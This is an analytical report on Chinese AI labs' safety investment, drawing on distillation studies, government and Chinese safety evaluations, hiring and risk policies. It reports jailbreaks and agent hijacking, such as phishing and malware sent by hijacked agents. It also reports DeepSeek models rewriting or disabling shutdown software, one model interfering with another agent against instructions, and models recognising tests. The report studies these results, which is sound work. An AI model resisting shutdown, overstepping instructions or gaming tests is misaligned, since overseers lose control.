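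The amount of data also differs. Even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were six times the medical training set, and Alibaba's alleged total was about 6,000 times as large. But a commercial lab mixes distilled answers with large amounts of other training data, which might dilute their effect.

The most important difference is that the researchers tested their student models straight after distillation, whereas a commercial developer can add a separate safety stage before release. Some small experiments suggest that such a stage works. In *DART* (2026), Pan, Liang and colleagues trained a student to judge whether a question about demographic groups requires treating them differently. Distillation made its judgements more accurate but its explanations more harmful. They found the explanations that had got worse, asked the same teacher for safer ones, and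 trained the student again. This removed 73% of the harmful cases and left accuracy at 69%, compared with 39% at the start.

A developer can also use distillation specifically to make a model safer. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher model that its designers altered until it refused almost everything, including harmless requests. The student models learned safety features from it but did not copy its excessive refusals when given 805 harmless instructions.

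These repairs require someone to collect suitable examples, retrain the model and test it again, which costs little for small models. A distilled model therefore doesn't have to have weak safeguards, although users can undo the repair if the developer publishes the weights.

### Does the saved money go into safety or speed?

In principle, distillation could leave a lab with more money and time for safety. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it makes development much faster and cheaper, and they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Suppose a lab had planned eight months of development and one month of safety testing, and distillation cuts development to five months. The lab could test for four months and still release on the original date. If it tests for one month and releases three months early, safety testing rises from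 11% to 17% of the schedule, but the model gets no extra testing.

No lab has disclosed which it chose, but their known behaviour suggests they prioritised speed. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shows how much MiniMax valued up-to-date capabilities, but it isn't evidence of the size of its safety team.

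Distillation could also leave less time for safety work, even if no one cuts its budget. The teacher's developer may have spent months learning what its model could do and how people might misuse it. The student gets some of the same abilities in weeks, so its developer has had less time to study them. An American or French start-up that distilled Claude would face the same problem, so this effect doesn't depend on replacing foreign models with domestic ones.

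The pressure to replace foreign models may still make distillation more attractive. A Chinese lab that has to match American models with fewer chips gains more from distillation than a lab with plenty of chips. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the lab can't openly buy Claude's outputs or ask Anthropic for help with safeguards. The American restrictions contribute to this at least as much as Beijing's purchasing rules do.

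American countermeasures might add another risk. The three agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful to the lab collecting it. If that lab doesn't notice, it could train a model on the degraded answers and pass the errors on to its customers. It is unknown whether the altered answers would also affect refusals.

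### Can dangerous skills stay behind too?

A foreign model's safeguards might also limit the dangerous skills that another model learns from its outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on the 41 browser-software tasks described earlier, which are part of the ExploitBench test. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76% with their outer safeguards switched off. Claude's filters block advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain many examples of ordinary programming but few of attacking software. Kimi K3 would then have learned general ability from Claude without learning to attack software equally well.

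The best support for this idea comes from Anthropic's account of Zhipu. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the attempt and Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's researchers then turned to another American lab's best model and to an older Claude model because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. Safeguards can evidently keep a skill out of one model's answers, but a developer can train on the outputs of several models, so the protection may be only as good as the safeguards on the least guarded model with that skill.

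There is also reason to doubt that this explains Kimi K3's score. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. That contradicts the idea that filtering a topic out of the answers keeps the student from gaining the skill, though Anthropic gives no figures for this either, and the finding supports its case against distillation.

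Anthropic launched Fable in June 2026, but it was switched off for much of that month, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Any Fable data must therefore have entered Kimi K3's training late. The agencies also list many older models as teachers, including earlier Claude models. Chinese models have trailed American ones on cyber tasks since at least early 2025, according to CAISI's measurements, so Kimi K3's low score may simply continue that pattern.

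Researchers could test the hypothesis by distilling the same student model twice, once from a teacher with its cyber filters on and once with them off, and comparing the two versions on ExploitBench. A much lower score with the filters on would mean that an American lab's spending on filters had limited what a Chinese model could do. The student's developer would deserve no credit for that limit, and the model's lack of skill would not stop it from attempting exploits.

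## How do Chinese models perform in outside safety tests?

Several recent Chinese models have done better in outside safety tests than earlier ones. Most still help with dangerous work more readily than the leading American products, and determined attackers can usually get past their safeguards. The models have also quickly become better at hacking, so better safeguards haven't necessarily made them less dangerous.

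Outside tests matter because Chinese labs publish few safety results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The labs may have run other tests privately.

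### The 2025 baseline

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers give to every model. Most of the benchmarks measured ability, but some measured security and safeguards.

CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents from their assigned tasks. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

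CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came next, in November 2025. CAISI measured its skill at hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and how far it repeated Chinese government positions. It published no results on hijacking or refusals, so the evaluation provides no baseline for judging the safeguards on Moonshot's later models. On one set of hacking challenges, Kimi solved 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Moonshot may have controlled content more tightly in Chinese because China's regulator cares most about that language, though Chinese training data could have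 had the same effect.

### GLM-5.2's mixed results

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking. CAISI ran it as an office assistant with simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. For the final measurement, testers used whichever attack had worked best against each model in each situation. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to create new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

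A model that blocks every known attack may still be vulnerable to others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others.

GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests more often when they were openly malicious. CAISI wrote 30 such requests, and the model refused most of them, even when testers added a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But on 10 of ExploitBench's browser-software tasks, it never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the user gives no sign of bad intent.

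Some users who give no such sign are defenders, like the Hugging Face staff who turned to GLM-5.2 after the attack on their platform. A model that never refuses this kind of work is useful to both attackers and their victims. CAISI's 10 tasks measure only whether the model is willing to do the work.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often and gave more detail than the American models, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a weapon.

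### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is much narrower. The two institutes ran only a selection of hacking tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They published the assessment in July, before Moonshot released the weights, and updated it in August.

Kimi K3 trailed the best American models but did better than GLM-5.2. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In the simulated network attack, it averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. However, the network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

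The difference between 32% and 24% may be slightly less exact than it looks. CAISI's own report, published two weeks earlier, scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark. Differences of a few points between reports may come from how the testers ran the model.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, but the institutes published no refusal rate and didn't test hijacking or biology. UK AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards also hardly interfered with its hacking tests on two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused occasionally, but not persistently enough to stop the tests.

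The four government evaluations overlap too little to show a clear trend in safeguards.

| Model and date of results | Hijacking | Openly malicious requests | Exploit development | Sensitive biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions | Complied with 94% under a common jailbreak | No refusal result | No result |
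| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No result | No result | No refusal result | No result |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No public attack succeeded | Refused most hacking requests, even with a jailbreak | Never refused in 10 tasks | Complied more than American models, less than other Chinese ones |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No result | No result | Safeguards did not prevent attempts | No result |

### What Chinese evaluators found

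Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tests models from several countries for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for signs that they could escape human control. Its first report, in late 2025, covered 15 developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had consistently low risk scores. Scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax had risen and then fallen in hacking, biology and chemistry. xAI, the American company that makes Grok, was the developer whose loss-of-control risk rose sharply. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, but did noticeably worse in biology.

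The trend since then has been mixed. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July, so new tests or scoring may account for part of the rise.

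Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. The August version was substantially safer than the April one, and its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models. DeepSeek commissioned the study, but Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the results.

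The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, when attackers adapted their methods as they went. Adding guardrails around the model recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With them, it did so in 12%.

Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October without money or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), it did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was near, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut that to 2%. In another test, it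 stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

### Did safety keep pace with ability?

Two Chinese groups found newer DeepSeek models safer than older ones, which is the best evidence of improvement within one company. CAISI's results also improved between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but those models come from different companies. Other Chinese models did worse than GLM-5.2 on hijacking and biology in the same evaluation, so Z.ai's progress may not represent the rest of the industry.

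Moonshot's progress is harder to judge, because nobody has published matching safeguard tests for successive Kimi models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when the researchers used one simple attack on its safeguards.

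Meanwhile, its hacking skill has grown. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, four months after Mythos 5, and anyone has been able to download it since November. UK AISI thinks the delay between closed and open-weight models has stayed about the same since July, when it was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Even with a steady delay, open-weight models keep gaining skills because the leading closed models keep improving.

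A new model can therefore have better safeguards than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old model agrees to help with 80% of harmful requests but succeeds at only 10% of the tasks it attempts. A harmful request then leads to a successful attack 8% of the time. If the new model agrees to only 40% of harmful requests but succeeds at 40% of the tasks, that figure doubles to 16%. If an attacker removes the safeguards altogether, it rises from 10% for the old model to 40% for the new one. A higher refusal rate alone therefore can't show that safety kept pace with capability.

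Concordia AI's August finding supports the same conclusion, as does the rapid rise in Kimi's hacking scores. The evidence is strongest for hacking. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 complied with fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, which suggests some progress, but the government tests don't track any single Chinese lab's biology results over time.

### Downloaded weights and filtered services

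CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It accessed the American models through their developers' online services and left those services' filters on for the safety tests. The safety tests therefore compared a Chinese model without added filters to American models with them. CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 might give different results on Z.ai's own service.

In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts less than a third as often with guardrails as without them.

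CAISI measured hacking ability with the American models' filters switched off, as in the Kimi K3 tests. It makes sense to switch the filters off for some tests and leave them on for others, but anyone who combines the results is comparing GLM-5.2 with an American product that the public can't use, because it has both its full hacking ability and its full set of filters.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a private safety index that compares models in much the same way. It tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models on local machines without safety filters. Artificial Analysis says it wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model, which is a good reason to leave filters out, since an attacker would not add them. But an ordinary customer of DeepSeek's service may get a safer product than the index suggests,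 and the index does not reflect the money the developer spent on filters.

CAISI tested the bare weights of GLM-5.2 with the model's refusals intact, but users can remove those refusals. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Comparing Chinese open-weight models with American ones would avoid much of this problem. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but its headline results on hijacking and jailbreaks don't report gpt-oss separately from the closed American models.

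### Testers with an interest, and models that recognise tests

The American and Chinese governments are rivals, and CAISI's political superiors have used its results to promote American products. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Political pressure could affect which models CAISI tests and which results it puts first, even if it reports every number honestly.

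Still, there is little sign that the main findings were invented for political reasons. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, which reflects well on Chinese AI. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's own benchmark scores to check that it was running the model correctly. UK AISI, which works for a different government, found that safeguards did just as little to hinder its hacking tests. Concordia AI, a Chinese evaluator working for DeepSeek, found that DeepSeek's safeguards became much weaker under attack.

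Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which is a problem for all the testers. Neo Research found that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones (Chow 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Concordia AI and Fangcun AI both saw signs of the same behaviour in DeepSeek's models.

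Recognising a test could distort a model's results in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in real use, or it may disable shutdown software because it has worked out that the situation is fictional and nothing is at stake. Concordia AI saw frequent test recognition on a shutdown benchmark and advises caution with those results, so its 40% figure could be too high or too low. Recognition matters less for hacking tests, which check whether the model produces a working exploit, though a model could still deliberately underperform.

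### What the scores imply about spending

None of these tests measured safety investment. DeepSeek's safeguards may have improved because its safety team grew, but DeepSeek could also have used better methods at the same cost, or trained on a competitor's answers, which can change how often a model refuses.

GLM-5.2 did well in hijacking tests and worse in biology tests, and commercial incentives could explain the difference. A hijacked agent harms the paying customer, by leaking passwords or sending fraudulent emails, while help with a biological weapon harms strangers. A developer in any country that cared only about sales would therefore work on hijacking first. Z.ai's motives are unknown, however, and one model is a small sample.

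The timing of the tests also limits what they show about substitution. Document 79 reportedly dates from 2022, three years before CAISI's first results on DeepSeek, and no comparable test exists from before the pressure to substitute began. DeepSeek's models became safer in 2026, while that pressure was growing, which counts against the simplest version of the erosion claim, that safety gets worse as substitution advances. But DeepSeek's safeguards might have improved faster without the pressure.

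Evaluators have not yet made the comparison suggested earlier, between labs that depend on state customers and labs that export. They have grouped models by country, by developer and by whether the weights are open, but not by who buys them.

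## What do Chinese labs put into safety work, and is it growing?

There are no public figures for how much any leading Chinese lab spends on safety or how many of its staff work on it. The labs' own announcements suggest that safety work has grown, mostly since August 2026. Examples include a new safety team at ByteDance, longer test reports and a model whose developer held back the weights for checks. Most of these steps are voluntary, and only a few clearly delayed a lab's work or reduced its sales. The labs took them while pressure to replace foreign technology was increasing, so that pressure did not prevent them. But the labs' total budgets have grown very fast, so safety's share may have fallen.

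### Hiring and safety teams

Job advertisements give outsiders some idea of a lab's priorities. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for Epoch AI, covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It lists which companies were hiring in eight areas, including coding, companion chatbots, robotics and wearable devices. Safety isn't one of the eight, and the study doesn't give the number of safety jobs. The companies may still have advertised some, since the study focused mainly on chips, products and sales.

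Even a count would be hard to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in the Asia Society report Triolo notes that it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control. A search for the word would probably find content moderators and network engineers as well as people who study whether a model resists being switched off. Headcounts would also be hard to compare between countries because labs ask for different amounts of experience. Wu and her co-authors found that Chinese labs asked technical applicants for an average of 1.6 years, while American labs asked for 5.5. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 years excluding advertisements that state no requirement.

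The clearest evidence of new hiring comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2026 its research unit, Seed, created an Alignment & Preparedness team and advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), a state-backed newspaper called Seed the first Chinese frontier lab with a standalone safety and alignment department. Other labs already had people doing such work in teams not devoted to it. Z.ai, for example, has staff who test its models' defences by attacking them.

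Seed also promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, which could mean comparable per team or per person. If Seed had nine model teams of 100 people each and a safety team of ten, safety would get 10% of the total with equal capacity per team, but only about 1% with equal capacity per person.

Two months earlier, ByteDance had reportedly formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, which grew out of a data team set up in 2023. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes the department's work as finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating training data. Some of that may make models safer, but it would be a mistake to count the whole department as safety staff because of its name.

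### Test reports, outside evaluators and a weaker product

Published results show only the minimum amount of safety testing, since labs pay for tests whether or not they publish the results. That minimum is low: in the SemiAnalysis count mentioned earlier, researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 Chinese releases, according to China Economic Review. Of the other 44, 13 had some disclosure but no test result that the researchers could match to the model.

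The count stops in mid-September 2026, and several companies have published more since then. Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent evaluations of frontier risks. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), no major Chinese AI company had done this before. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the assessment of V4 Pro described earlier. The fee may have been small, but DeepSeek also risked bad publicity by giving up any veto.

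Moonshot may have given up more. Thorbecke reports that it reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which presumably made the product less useful to security professionals. Removing a skill also protects an open-weight model better than a refusal does, because a user who strips out the safeguards would still have to train the skill back in. But Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests, so either the reduction was modest or the model would otherwise have been even stronger.

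Thorbecke also sees caution in Alibaba's decision to keep the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. But the lab leaders Graylin met in Shanghai described Alibaba's closed models as a business decision, and wanting to charge for its best model could be reason enough for the company to keep it closed, even without safety concerns.

### Two judgements about the labs' priorities

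Graylin found in conversations at the July conference that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance duty. A co-founder of Neo Research, which studied how Chinese models recognise tests, takes a similar view. He said Western labs had invested more in alignment research while Chinese labs had concentrated more on capability benchmarks, according to a report on the study reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

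Both men know the field, but neither gives a budget or a headcount. General statements about Chinese labs also hide differences between them. In Neo Research's own tests, an old and well-known jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

The two judgements also date from June and July 2026, before ByteDance's new team, Tencent's report and DeepSeek's outside assessment. They may already be out of date for some companies, even if they were right at the time.

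### Commitments, institutes and frameworks

The state and its research institutes started safety work earlier than most labs, but none of their main steps since late 2024 requires developers to spend money on frontier risks.

| Step | Does it bind labs? | What does it cost them? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry safety commitments, December 2024 | No | Whatever each signatory chooses to spend |
| CnAISDA, a network of safety institutes, February 2025 | No | Nothing required |
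| Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on frontier risks | No | Nothing, unless a lab adopts its methods |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, three versions, 2024 to 2026 | No | Nothing directly |
| Official warnings about loss of control, 2026 | No | Nothing directly |

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed the industry commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to red-team their models and be open about what the models can and can't do. Nobody can fine a company for breaking these promises. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 releases in almost six years, and some of those may predate the signing.

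The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. It has no single testing body like UK AISI. Triolo calls it a network of organisations and thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. In his view, Beijing is dividing safety work among laboratories, universities and standards bodies, as it has done with semiconductors.

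The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the most technically capable of these. It trains large models itself, so its engineers understand how such models work. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks, and a safety programme called AI45. But Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can legally demand access to a company's model before release. The lab is also a developer, so it would be judging its competitors.

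Its work has still influenced at least one lab. With Concordia AI, the laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which sets out "red lines" that models should not cross. DeepSeek's new risk policy refers to these categories, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The government has a separate document with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee called TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, published version 2.0. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as an update of the 2024 original that also explores ways to grade risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework isn't binding but could give early notice of technical standards, and possibly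 of regulations. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, and Thorbecke writes that it explicitly adds loss-of-control risks.

Officials' warnings also became more specific. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Xi Jinping had mentioned loss of control in his speech at the Shanghai conference, his first known reference to it as a risk specific to AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, cautions that the speech doesn't make clear whether Chinese leaders worry about misaligned models the way safety researchers do.

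Legislation has moved more slowly. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

If Graylin is right that labs mostly do what regulators require, these non-binding documents could matter a great deal. A lab that treats safety as compliance has little reason to study loss of control until officials ask about it. Officials began asking in 2026, and a careful company would prepare before the law required it. *AI Safety in China #26*, from Concordia AI, reports that the industry ministry's research institute, CAICT, also added deception and loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026. Labs that want a good rating therefore have another reason to work on both.

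### GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's release rules

The Chinese lab Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for safety reasons. On 14 August 2026 the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. No regulation is known to have required the delay.

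Two weeks is a substantial delay for Z.ai. GLM-5.2 had come out about two months before, so the pause took up roughly a quarter of the time between the two models. The commercial cost may have been lower than that suggests, because users who can't download a model may pay to use it through the developer's service.

The protection ended once Z.ai published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this release with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. The two weeks were still useful if defenders fixed vulnerable software or the testers found faults that Z.ai could correct. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai had tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. If that is true, Z.ai looks less cautious, because the tests addressed a danger that it had worked to create.

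DeepSeek went further on 3 December by stating when it would withhold a model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies to four areas of risk: cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

- A model in tier L1 is less capable in the area concerned than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights once it passes the ordinary safety assessment.
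- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but are not as capable as the best closed ones. They need extra analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from a new ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish them only if the remaining risk is well short of its red lines, and it must keep a written record of the decision.

DeepSeek will test any model it plans to release for download without the filters that protect its online service. A model approved for the online service will now need separate approval for download. Both rules should mean more testing, though DeepSeek has not attached a budget to them. The ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as security, law, product and operations, so DeepSeek may not need to hire anyone new. Some members may also work for the teams that want the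 model released.

The tiers depend on what other companies have already released. A DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, would fall into L1 for cyber attacks and need no committee approval on that ground, even though a model that strong would have been at the frontier only months earlier. DeepSeek could argue that its model adds little danger because attackers can already download Kimi, but if every lab reasoned this way, the least careful lab would set the standard for the rest.

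It is too early to say whether the rules will ever stop a release. Liu (2026) doubts in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that companies in such a competitive industry will always keep promises they wrote themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### Growth in amount and growth in share

This growth in safety work, like the improvement in DeepSeek's test results, came while pressure to replace foreign models was rising. That is further evidence against the simplest version of the claim that such pressure erodes safety investment. According to Carnegie's account of CnAISDA, the Chinese government kept pursuing self-sufficiency across AI technology in 2025 while it began to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks. By late 2026, Chinese labs were publishing more about safety than ever before.

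This doesn't show that the pressure helped, or even that it did no harm. The burst of activity in the second half of 2026 has better explanations, which have little to do with state companies replacing their office software. Chinese models had become good enough at hacking to worry their own developers, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

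Safety spending can also grow while its share of the research and development budget shrinks. Z.ai's total research and development budget rose by 45% in 2025, but the company doesn't disclose how much goes to safety. As an invented example, if safety spending was 5 of every 100 yuan in 2024 and grew by 30%, it would have reached 6.5 yuan while the budget reached 145. Its share would have fallen from 5% to about 4.5%.

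DeepSeek's funding may be growing even faster. It raised 50 billion yuan earlier in 2026, some of it from the Chinese government, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reports that by October it was raising at least $12 billion more. With that much new money, DeepSeek could hire dozens of safety researchers and still spend a smaller share of its budget on safety than before.

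The share of a lab's budget that goes to safety is the better measure of its priorities. If substitution pressure makes managers value speed more and safety less, that share should fall even in years when budgets are growing. For the public, the amount spent often matters more, because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons costs about the same at a large lab as at a small one. However, a lab that releases more models, with more dangerous abilities, also needs more tests, so an amount that rises by 10% a year may be too small even if the share looks respectable.

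*China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. That is a 58% increase, but it compares only two months. Many of the research groups are at universities, so the count is weak evidence of the labs' own spending. The available funding figures are too broad to show how much money goes to safety research.

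#### Labs close to the state and labs that export

Figures from Wu and her co-authors also allow a rough comparison between labs that depend on the state and labs that export. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, while Z.ai earned 9.8% abroad. Z.ai's job advertisements name government bodies and state-owned companies as target customers, and 73.7% of its revenue came from running models on customers' own equipment. Z.ai still delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, although it should be among the first labs to become careless if guaranteed state demand has that effect. DeepSeek, which Graylin describes as partly state-owned and expecting state support, adopted the three-tier policy.

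These two cases count against the idea that dependence on the state makes a lab neglect frontier risks. They are weak evidence, partly because Z.ai and DeepSeek make some of China's most capable open-weight models, which gives them more to test. They may also have acted because of their ties to the state, since a lab that relies on official goodwill has good reason to show concern about loss of control soon after Xi has mentioned it.

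## Do labs that are not under substitution pressure invest more?

The three leading American labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, show much more evidence of safety work than any Chinese lab. But xAI, an American company that faces no substitution pressure, scores below two of the three Chinese labs that experts have graded alongside it. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole gap to substitution pressure. No developer publishes its full safety budget, so the comparison relies on grades for what companies do and disclose.

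### How the AI Safety Index works

The fullest set of grades is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July. The institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators, grouped into six domains:

- risk assessment, meaning the tests a company has run on its current models
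- current harms, which includes results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks, a company's written rules for handling dangerous models
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

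Little of this evidence measures investment directly. The institute's survey asked companies how many technical staff work on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. This is a partial exception to Chinese labs' silence about staffing. The number is hard to compare with anything, because Z.ai's answer to the previous survey, 20 to 30 people, also counted its evaluation and post-training teams, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their safety teams without giving their size.

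### Grades by exposure to substitution

If substitution pressure were the main reason for weak safety work, companies exposed to it should do worse than companies that aren't. The table sorts the nine companies by their exposure to limits on the chips they can buy and to domestic demand for a national supplier. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

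| Company | Exposure | July 2026 grade | July 2026 score | December 2025 score | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Chip limits and protected home market | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Chip limits and protected home market | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 | No |
| DeepSeek | Chip limits and protected home market | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | No |
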